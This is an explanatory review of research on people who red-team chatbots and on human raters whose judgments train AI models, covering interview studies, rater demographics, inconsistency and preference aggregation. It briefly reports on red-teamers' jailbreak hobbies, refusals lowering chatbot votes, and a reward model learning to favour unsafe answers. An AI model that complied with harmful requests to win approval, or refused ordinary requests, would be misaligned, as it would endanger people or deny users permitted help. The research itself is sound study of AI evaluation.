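Many of the first people to attack chatbots did it for fun. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. The participants included professional security testers, academics, an artist and a cannabis farm worker. Most did it in their own time, mainly out of curiosity, for fun or out of concern about the technology. Some also wanted a job in the field or attention on social media.

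These motives influenced what they tried. Several treated the activity as a game, with goals such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They shared their results openly and improved on each other's ideas. They were often satisfied with a surprising answer, even when it wasn't the one they had sought.

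A fraudster has different reasons to continue or stop. One funny failure earns nothing, but a method that works on one victim in ten may be worth months of effort. The fraudster also has reason to keep that method secret, because publishing it would help the company fix the flaw. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed said they had no wish to do harm. The researchers accept that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview, but they were studying people who share their methods openly, which most criminals don't do.

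The participants nevertheless foresaw much of what followed. Without being asked directly about harms, they mentioned phone scams, personalised scam emails and automated hacking. One imagined bots that would try every commonly known exploit on every website, day and night, which is close to what the NCSC described almost four years later. Some of their other predictions were wrong, such as a robot that might take somebody's eye out. But people whose own attacks look nothing like a criminal's can still be good at predicting crimes, and a developer could ask red-teamers for predictions as well as attacks.

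Employers can restrict professional red-teamers in ways they can't restrict real attackers. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. One interviewee worked in a team of four at a social media company, where each member monitored an assigned list of keywords and the team's discussions stayed within those lists. Another said that managers had ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

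Few participants drew on research about users to decide which harms to look for. Red-teaming often took place on a finished product just before its release, too late to influence the design. Some participants tried to imagine a user's point of view. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, participants gave vague answers, ranging from people who easily believe misinformation to teenagers to the customers of one shopping site. One company did recruit particularly aggressive users to join its professional testers, but it used them as attackers, not as a source of information about ordinary customers.

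For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. They found that the way these practitioners thought about risk led them to overlook who the user is, where the conversation takes place and how it develops over several turns. The researchers attribute this partly to red-teaming's military origins, which encourage people to think of harm as something an enemy inflicts. People who think that way have little reason to test requests for ordinary advice, the largest category of complaint in STAR's comparison.

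Both interview studies used small, non-random samples, and Ren and colleagues' participants all worked in China, so the studies can't show what share of red teams ignores research on users. They do offer an explanation for the gap in STAR's data, one that has little to do with the red-teamers' age, sex or nationality. Hiring a more representative group would not help much if everyone then received the same list of keywords.

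### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

A company can fix flaws before criminals use them only if its testers find the same flaws that criminals would. Computer-security researchers have studied for years how often different people find the same software flaw, because governments that secretly keep flaws for spying need to know how likely someone else is to discover them.

Two 2017 studies reached considerably different estimates of how often different people find the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and exploits unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including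 web browsers and Android. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

Ablon and Bogart compared a secret collection of flaws with public disclosures, while Herr and colleagues mainly counted duplicate reports from people searching the same popular programs. Neither study could count flaws that other attackers had found and kept to themselves, so both probably underestimate how often two parties know of the same flaw.

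The direction of the comparison also matters, because protection depends on the share of attackers' flaws that defenders know. If defenders know of 1,000 flaws, attackers know of 100, and 50 are on both lists, then defenders know 50% of the attackers' flaws, while attackers know only 5% of the defenders'. The RAND estimate is closer to the first percentage because it starts from a collection suitable for attacks. If that estimate held for AI models, a red team could fix many real flaws and still miss most of the ones attackers know.

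The overlap may be greater for chatbots. Anyone can attack one in ordinary language. Inie and colleagues' participants published what they found, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. Both 2017 estimates also predate AI tools that search for flaws. The NCSC says a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Attackers and defenders who run the same tools should find more of the same flaws, and whoever runs them first and acts on the results has the advantage.

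AI companies could measure the overlap themselves by recording each weakness that their red teams find, then checking it against the weaknesses that banned attackers had used. The comparison would also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses nobody has found. If two groups search independently,

total weaknesses ≈ (found by red team × found by attackers) ÷ found by both.

If the red team's list has 40 weaknesses, the attackers' list has 20, and eight are on both, the estimated total is 100. The red team would have found 40% of what the attackers used, and neither side would know about 48 of the weaknesses. Both groups probably look in the easy places first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The attackers' list would also contain only the weaknesses used by people the company had caught.

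## How raters' backgrounds change their judgments

Most raters, unlike attackers, who hide their identities, will give their age, gender and ethnicity if asked, so researchers can test directly whether different kinds of people judge the same answer differently. Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets, DICES and PRISM.

### A hundred opinions of each conversation

Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings of each item, too few to compare groups. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. Each rater answered 16 questions about problems such as harmful advice, bias and misinformation,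 and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A companion set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the US and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

The remaining 104 raters on the smaller set chose "safe" about 60% of the time and "unsafe" 33% of the time. The company's own safety experts also labelled these conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of all the conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. Who was wrong depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters had. If their job was to extend the company's judgment, they missed about 105 unsafe conversations, but if they were evidence of what the public considers unsafe, the experts were too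 strict.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ethnicity, gender and age affected raters' judgments in combination, and that their influence depended on the content, such as how harmful the conversation was. *GRASP* (2023) measures how much the members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders, then shuffles the group labels to see how often chance would produce the same pattern. It found systematic disagreement between combinations of groups in two datasets. But the groups shrink quickly as traits are combined. Among the 104 DICES raters, each combination of age and ethnicity has about eight people, or about four when also split by gender.

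### Letting people choose the subject

Whereas DICES raters judged other people's conversations, participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) judged their own. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. The US and UK samples had 300 people each and roughly matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations, some on any subject and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider that recorded values from 1 to 100.

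The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is noise, because random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models. The topics people chose may also explain some of the differences. One model did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. A group that talks more about politics could produce a different ranking even if it had the same tastes as other groups.

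Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that choose one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model the population liked less. In the US, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white.

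The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others chosen at random, so no single choice could please most people. The study's 1,500 participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

### Age, politics and ethnicity in a chatbot ranking

HUMAINE, the ranking that corrects its votes by post-stratification, is much larger. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. The participants were recruited to fill 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or called a tie, both overall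 and on four qualities such as communication style.

Every participant has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation, so a simple comparison of age groups could pick up differences in politics. Petrova and colleagues separate these influences with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

1. Give each chatbot a skill score for the average rater.
2. Add an adjustment for each of the rater's three groups. A chatbot might gain 0.2 among people under 35 and lose 0.2 among people over 54. For each characteristic, the adjustments average out to zero. The model multiplies their sum by 1/√3, so that three characteristics together have about the same weight as one would have alone.
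3. Subtract chatbot B's total from chatbot A's to get A's advantage, η. The probabilities of the three outcomes are then P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z and P(B wins) = e^−η / Z, where ν measures how readily people declare ties and Z = e^η + e^−η + ν makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Estimate all the scores and adjustments together from all the votes. The method pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the data clearly support it, so a few odd votes in one group have little effect.
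5. Weight the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. Then calculate how many points each chatbot would expect from one contest against each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Suppose ν is 0.22 and A's advantage is 0.4 among younger raters but −0.2 among older ones. Younger raters would then choose A 63% of the time and B 28%, while older raters would choose A 36% of the time and B 54%.

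Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one.

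Ranks can exaggerate small differences between models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some would change places by chance even if every age group had the same tastes. But chance affects the political and ethnic rankings too, so it doesn't easily explain why the figure for age is about twice as large.

The statistical model adds the three adjustments together, so it cannot represent a preference that only older Asian Democrats have, for example. The DICES analyses suggest that such combinations can matter. The census weights also correct for only three of the ways people who sign up for Prolific may differ from the public.

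All three of HUMAINE's authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should recruit varied samples, though it has released the data so that others can check it.

HUMAINE also suggests that some questions yield little useful information, whoever is in the sample. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport rarely gives a model the chance to do something dangerous. Petrova and colleagues recommend judging safety with specially designed scenarios, which a more representative sample could not replace.

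### Group averages and individual raters

Researchers disagree about how much a rater's background matters. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a scale of 1 to 5. After adjusting for which comment was being scored, they found that Black participants gave scores about 0.29 points higher than White participants. Women and men gave almost identical scores.

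Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed the same ratings and found no clear effect of any background characteristic on its own. They also found none in a second dataset, on hate speech. A likely reason for the disagreement is how the two analyses treat people who rate many comments. Participants in the offensiveness study rated about 50 each, and someone who takes offence easily will give high scores to most of them. If a fifth of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people, one person's 50 scores are worth only about five scores from different people when estimating a group's average:

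50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6.

Pei and Jurgens adjusted for the comment but not for the individual rater, which can make group differences look more certain than they are. Maurer and colleagues adjusted for both.

Background may still matter despite their result. With only 262 people, the analysis could have missed a gap of 0.29 points, and its method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. Some effects also depended on the text. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Similarly, in STAR, most of the gap between members of a targeted group and outsiders came from hate speech.

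In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) gave information about raters' groups to programs that predict how each person will judge toxic comments. This did not significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average.

In a larger test, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) trained a language model to predict people's ratings, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of the DICES conversations. Some versions of the model saw only the text, while others also saw the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education, a number that identified the rater, or both. Background improved the predictions somewhat for raters who had appeared in the training data. The identifying number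 improved them much more, and adding background to it made no substantial difference. For new raters, background was practically no help. It had mainly helped with people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, because the model could use that combination to recognise them.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a predictor whose parts can specialise in different groups of raters. On toxicity ratings from more than 17,000 people, the predictor beat the rival methods in every demographic group, though not on the DICES dataset. But it also learned about individual raters, some of whom appeared in both the training and test data. The overlap was 40% for toxicity and 92% for offensiveness, where it also did well. Part of its advantage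 may therefore come from what it learned about individual raters rather than their groups.

Both sides can be right, because a reliable difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting what one person thinks. Suppose strict people object to 90% of borderline jokes and lenient people to 10%. In group A, 60% of people are strict, and in group B, 40% are. If the groups are equally large, a developer who tries to guess whether someone will object to a joke does this well:

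| What the developer knows about the person | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Their group | 58% |
| Whether they are strict or lenient | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

If group A objects to 58% of jokes and group B to 42%, a survey of 500 people from each would almost certainly detect the gap, and a pool of raters drawn from only one group could give the wrong majority label. But once the developer knows how strict a rater is, knowing the rater's group doesn't help predict their judgments.

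The example also shows that a demographically balanced pool can still misrepresent users. If strict people are more eager to do rating work, so that 70% of the raters in both groups are strict, raters object 66% of the time, compared with 50% for users. Reweighting by group leaves the 66% unchanged. Demographic matching can leave larger errors when raters' backgrounds explain less of their judgments.

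### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater's past answers predict their judgments better than their background does only if the rater is reasonably consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many aren't. One PRISM participant saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot. Because these cases were chosen for their inconsistency, they don't show how common inconsistency is.

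The paper uses one definition of similar material but gives two rates at which PRISM participants scored it inconsistently, 20% (136 of 683 pairs of ratings) and 55% (24,138 of 43,933). The larger set may include pairs of different models' answers to a single message, which participants could score differently without being inconsistent. PRISM has roughly that many such pairs.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

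Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in simulated panels of five raters, removing the less consistent half of the pool flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. They did not use repeated answers to the same question. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

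This measure can penalise good judgment, because someone who gives 10 to a harmless question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking will look less consistent than someone who gives both 80. That could explain part of the 13-point gap. An appendix reports that verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Some verdicts therefore changed simply because different people were voting. The result is good evidence that a small panel's verdicts depend on who is on it, but weaker evidence that the remaining raters' verdicts are closer to the truth.

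Raters' age, ethnicity, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in their consistency, so screening by background would not have solved the problem. However, that analysis included 97 raters, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

Unstable answers also complicate what it means for a sample to be representative. For example, two populations might each choose A half the time. In one, half the people always choose A and the rest always choose B, while in the other, everyone chooses at random. A representative sample that answers once gives the same 50% for both, with the same margin of error. Only asking again distinguishes them, because everyone in the first population repeats their answer, but only half of the second does. A developer could satisfy the first population by offering two versions of the model, but this wouldn't help the second.

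Random instability of this kind averages out over a large sample. Errors do more damage when wording, order or fatigue pushes many people in the same direction. Even a perfect cross-section of users would give a misleading average if an unusually worded question shifted their answers this way. A developer needs to specify whose judgments it wants and under what conditions, and choose the questions and setting as carefully as the raters.

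### What people ask for and what they reward

People may also have stable preferences that they describe poorly. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the priorities 1,396 PRISM participants stated in the survey with the scores they gave to 29,347 answers. The researchers compared answers that the same person scored for the same message, so differences in how generously people scored cancelled out.

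The survey asked about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but some features it left out mattered a great deal. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the score. PRISM told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, so the length result doesn't show that people prefer long essays to short ones.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important. They found no clear link on average when they used simple text measures, such as counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content. But people who gave a quality high priority did favour models that other participants considered strong on it, so the stated priorities contained information that the text measures mostly missed. Specific requests were informative too, since people who had asked for shorter answers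 in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones.

Knowing more about a person still barely helped predict their choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the model learned patterns that did not hold for new people. The best source of personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a better model of what people have in common raised it by 1.11.

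Chen and colleagues estimate that people still differ in how much they reward length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If those rewards follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. But the researchers could not reliably identify those people from a typical history of six conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to 530 of the participants after two years and, according to Chen and colleagues, likewise found only marginal gains from training on a person's own preferences. A developer can therefore get a reasonable estimate of average taste from a pool of raters and still be unable to identify the people whose preferences it doesn't fit.

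### Answers that no participant gave

A paid worker in an online study can now paste the questions into a chatbot, which violates the study's assumption that the worker is the one answering. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM participants from submitting AI-written survey responses. HUMAINE used a language model to look for one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort, and removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings. But a fluent message from a chatbot shows none of those signs, and neither precaution measures how many workers answer with AI.

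If even a small share of workers let a chatbot choose for them, a close result could change. Suppose 48% of people prefer answer A, but a popular chatbot picks A 80% of the time. If one worker in ten uses the chatbot's choice, the measured preference for A is 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 80% = 51.2%, so A wins even though most people don't prefer it. Weighting the data to match the census does not help, because the chatbot's choices are recorded under the worker's age and ethnicity. Keeping only the raters with the highest agreement could make the error worse, because workers who use the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another.

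Some researchers openly use AI to imitate groups missing from a rater pool. They tell a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman in her fifties. Xu and colleagues found that these ratings agreed moderately well with human ones, and that the best way to combine the two depended on the dataset.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared predictions from 23 openly available models with 43,402 human ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales. They measured how closely each model reproduced the spread of answers in a group, not only the average. When the models were given no instructions about identity, their predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated raters. For models without instruction training, the additional error for Black raters was equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability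 by one point on the scale.

Asking the models to answer as someone with a particular identity made this imbalance worse. Their judgments moved closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Profiles that combined two characteristics widened the imbalance further. The problem appeared in models trained to follow instructions but not in versions without that training, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect the training is a cause.

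A model told to answer as a member of a group can miss disagreement within that group. In one example, four women rated an angry joke about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the top two ratings. Four people are far too few to represent women, but the model's answer reflected much less disagreement than theirs. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better. A developer would need ratings from members of each group to check, so the imitation is hardest to test for the groups whose ratings are missing.

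## What a model learns when the raters change

Differences between raters affect users only if they change what the trained model writes. A model learns from thousands of judgments at once, so differences between groups of raters could average out or be too small to have an effect. The most direct test is to train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare their outputs.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

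Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this test with 1,095 people in the US and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person read five answers that a chatbot without safety filters had given to prompts about gender. For some answers, the researchers had told it to respond as someone who believes in patriarchy, or as an empathetic person. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. They gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, and raters of the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

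Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The paper presents these as percentage differences in the ratings, which makes them sound larger than they are. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man with 18% lower odds would have a 45% chance.

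Ali and colleagues then further trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other, without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not.

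Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The differences between raters therefore carried over to the models, but they were small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. The choice of group had no detectable effect on the quality the models weren't trained on. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored about the same on emotional awareness as models trained on men's.

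The effects were consistent across the seven models, but these were not independent tests, because every model learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If those participants happened to be unusual, all seven models would share the error. Black and White participants also rated partly different answers. If the researchers drew the 690 matching ratings from White participants at random, the two groups would have had only about a third of their answers in common.

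It is also unclear which users would benefit from the differences. Two experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's judgments and agreed with about 85% of them, but the study's rater groups disagreed from the start about what counts as emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of White or liberal raters. To find out whether a model trained on one group's ratings serves that group better, researchers would need members of both groups to judge both models without knowing which was which.

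### Technical choices with larger effects

The way Ali and colleagues processed the ratings mattered more than whether they came from women or men. The table shows how much each approach changed toxicity, compared with no further training:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
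| Two-point scale, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote on each answer | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score for each answer | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Moving from two points to five made a difference of 0.044, and keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made one of 0.084. The amount of data may explain some of this, because the two-point scale discarded neutral ratings and requiring full agreement left only about 15% of the answers. But averaging and majority voting started from the same 1,761 answers, and averaging still reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did. If two raters agree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly disagrees, a majority vote records the same result as if all three had agreed.

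The training method had an even larger effect. In models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020. That gap is four times the one between women's and men's ratings. But a better training method can't make up for the wrong raters, because it only helps a model reach the target that the raters set.

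### How closely reward models match different groups

An older approach starts with finished models and looks for the people whose views they resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. According to *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), later studies confirmed that language models have political leanings. They also found that models sometimes refuse survey questions or change their answers when the format changes, which makes their opinions hard to measure.

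Reward models avoid the problem of refusals because they only give scores. Elle had seven of them score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

Alignment with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. The choice of reward model mattered more than the demographic group. But on the Pew questions, the groups tended to rank in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were most aligned with people from the American South with less formal education. This is surprising if reward models simply copy their raters, since the raters in the best-documented early projects were mostly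 graduates.

The ranking of groups may partly reflect how divided each group is, because the reward model's scores are converted to percentages. If the model gives two answers almost the same score, the percentages come out near 50–50. An evenly divided group will then look well represented, and a group in which 90% agree will look badly represented, although the model barely distinguishes between the answers.

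Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used people's choices instead of their survey opinions. They counted how often each of nine reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the PRISM participant who had scored them. For each demographic characteristic, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The gap ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, from 2.7 to 8.1 for location and from 0.8 to 5.6 for gender.

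A gap between the highest and lowest of many groups can be wide by chance, especially if some groups are small. One reward model had a ten-point gap between religions that was not statistically significant (P = 0.22). Many of the other gaps were significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treats every comparison as independent, even though each participant supplied many.

The training data seem to matter. Two of the reward models were built on the same language model but trained on different preference datasets, and their gaps between religions were 14.9 and 9.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven distribution of raters around the world causes some of the gaps. This is plausible, but the study could not check it because developers often do not document who their raters were.

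### What anonymous votes leave out

Even raters who match the users exactly in makeup can produce a model that suits those users poorly, because of how training combines the raters' votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. The match is exact only with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model. DPO produces the same ranking under similar conditions.

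*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If each person compares every pair of options, red wins seven times, blue six times and green twice. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people like blue best. If green were not an option, blue would beat red by three to two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that an answer can get a high score by being acceptable against many alternatives, even if another answer has stronger support in a direct comparison.

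The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single model for everyone should aim for the highest average reward across types of user. They give an example with two equally common types and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
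| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Borda count | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward, but answer 1 has the highest Borda count. To get the Borda count, apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each type and average the two results:

1. Type A picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−5</sup>), or 99.3%, and type B does so 0.2% of the time. Answer 1 therefore wins 49.8% of these comparisons.
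2. Against answer 3, answer 1 wins 88.1% of the time with type A and 26.9% with type B, an average of 57.5%.
3. If all three answers are equally likely to be the alternative, answer 1 sometimes faces a copy of itself, which counts as 50%. Its Borda count is the average of 49.8%, 57.5% and 50%, or about 0.52.
4. Answer 2 wins 50.2% of the time against answer 1 and 52.0% against answer 3, which gives it about 0.51.

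Type B likes answer 2 far more than answer 3, but a vote records only which answer it prefers, so most of the strength of that preference is lost.

The winner also depends on which answers the raters see, even if the raters and their preferences stay the same. If answer 3 is the alternative 2% of the time and the other two share the rest equally, answer 2 has the higher Borda count, but at 4%, answer 1 does. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from Pew surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136.

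Collecting more anonymous votes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone in one population values answer A 0.41 points more than answer B, so each person picks A 60% of the time. In another population, 82% of people value A one point more and 18% value B ten points more. A random vote again goes to A 60% of the time. A has the higher average reward in the first population and B in the second, but the votes look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there is more than one type of user, anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which answer has the higher average reward.

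Developers can do better if they record which votes came from the same person. In the second population, those records would show that some people almost always choose B. Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO uses pairs of votes by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary. They also devised a method that learns only from comparisons on which every type of rater agrees. In a test with simulated raters who liked long, short or medium-length text, this second method raised the share of pairs that a reward model ordered correctly from 89.6% to 93.9%.

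This seems to contradict Ali and colleagues, who got their worst results from answers with full agreement. But Ali and colleagues lost about 85% of their answers. Shirali and colleagues did not run short of data, because they kept drawing simulated votes until all the types of user agreed. Also, two or three raters who happen to agree do not represent every type of user.

The average reward is a debatable target. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large difference in reward means that someone chooses consistently, not that they care strongly about the choice. Someone who always picks bullet points over paragraphs may hardly mind getting paragraphs. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

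### Preference datasets that conflict

Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, which can mix raters with opposite preferences. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these conflicts. They represented the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, then used a small neural network to break that difference down into 32 features, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for the answers' length.

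In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

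These datasets came from different people in different situations. LMArena users vote on responses to their own requests, so a refusal denies them something they wanted. A paid rater has less reason to mind a refusal. The same person might mark down a harmful answer as a paid rater and vote against a refusal on LMArena. If so, matching the two groups by age or politics would not remove the conflict.

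Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested whether it gave the safe answer the highest score. It did so only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the preference against refusals was most relevant. Accuracy rose by 37 percentage points, but only to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests.

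Reversing a vote goes further than removing it because it replaces the user's judgment with the researchers'. In Coyne's terms, the researchers stopped treating the voters as evidence of what users want and began treating them as an unreliable extension of the designers' judgment. Reversing votes is easy to defend when the request is for help with a crime, but a developer could use the same technique to reverse any preference it disliked.

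Datasets can also give a false impression of what their raters value. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model might still learn to penalise answers for emphasising sustainability even where it matters. Recruiting more representative raters would not prevent this mistake, but showing raters answers in which sustainability is relevant might.

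### Models tested on the people who trained them

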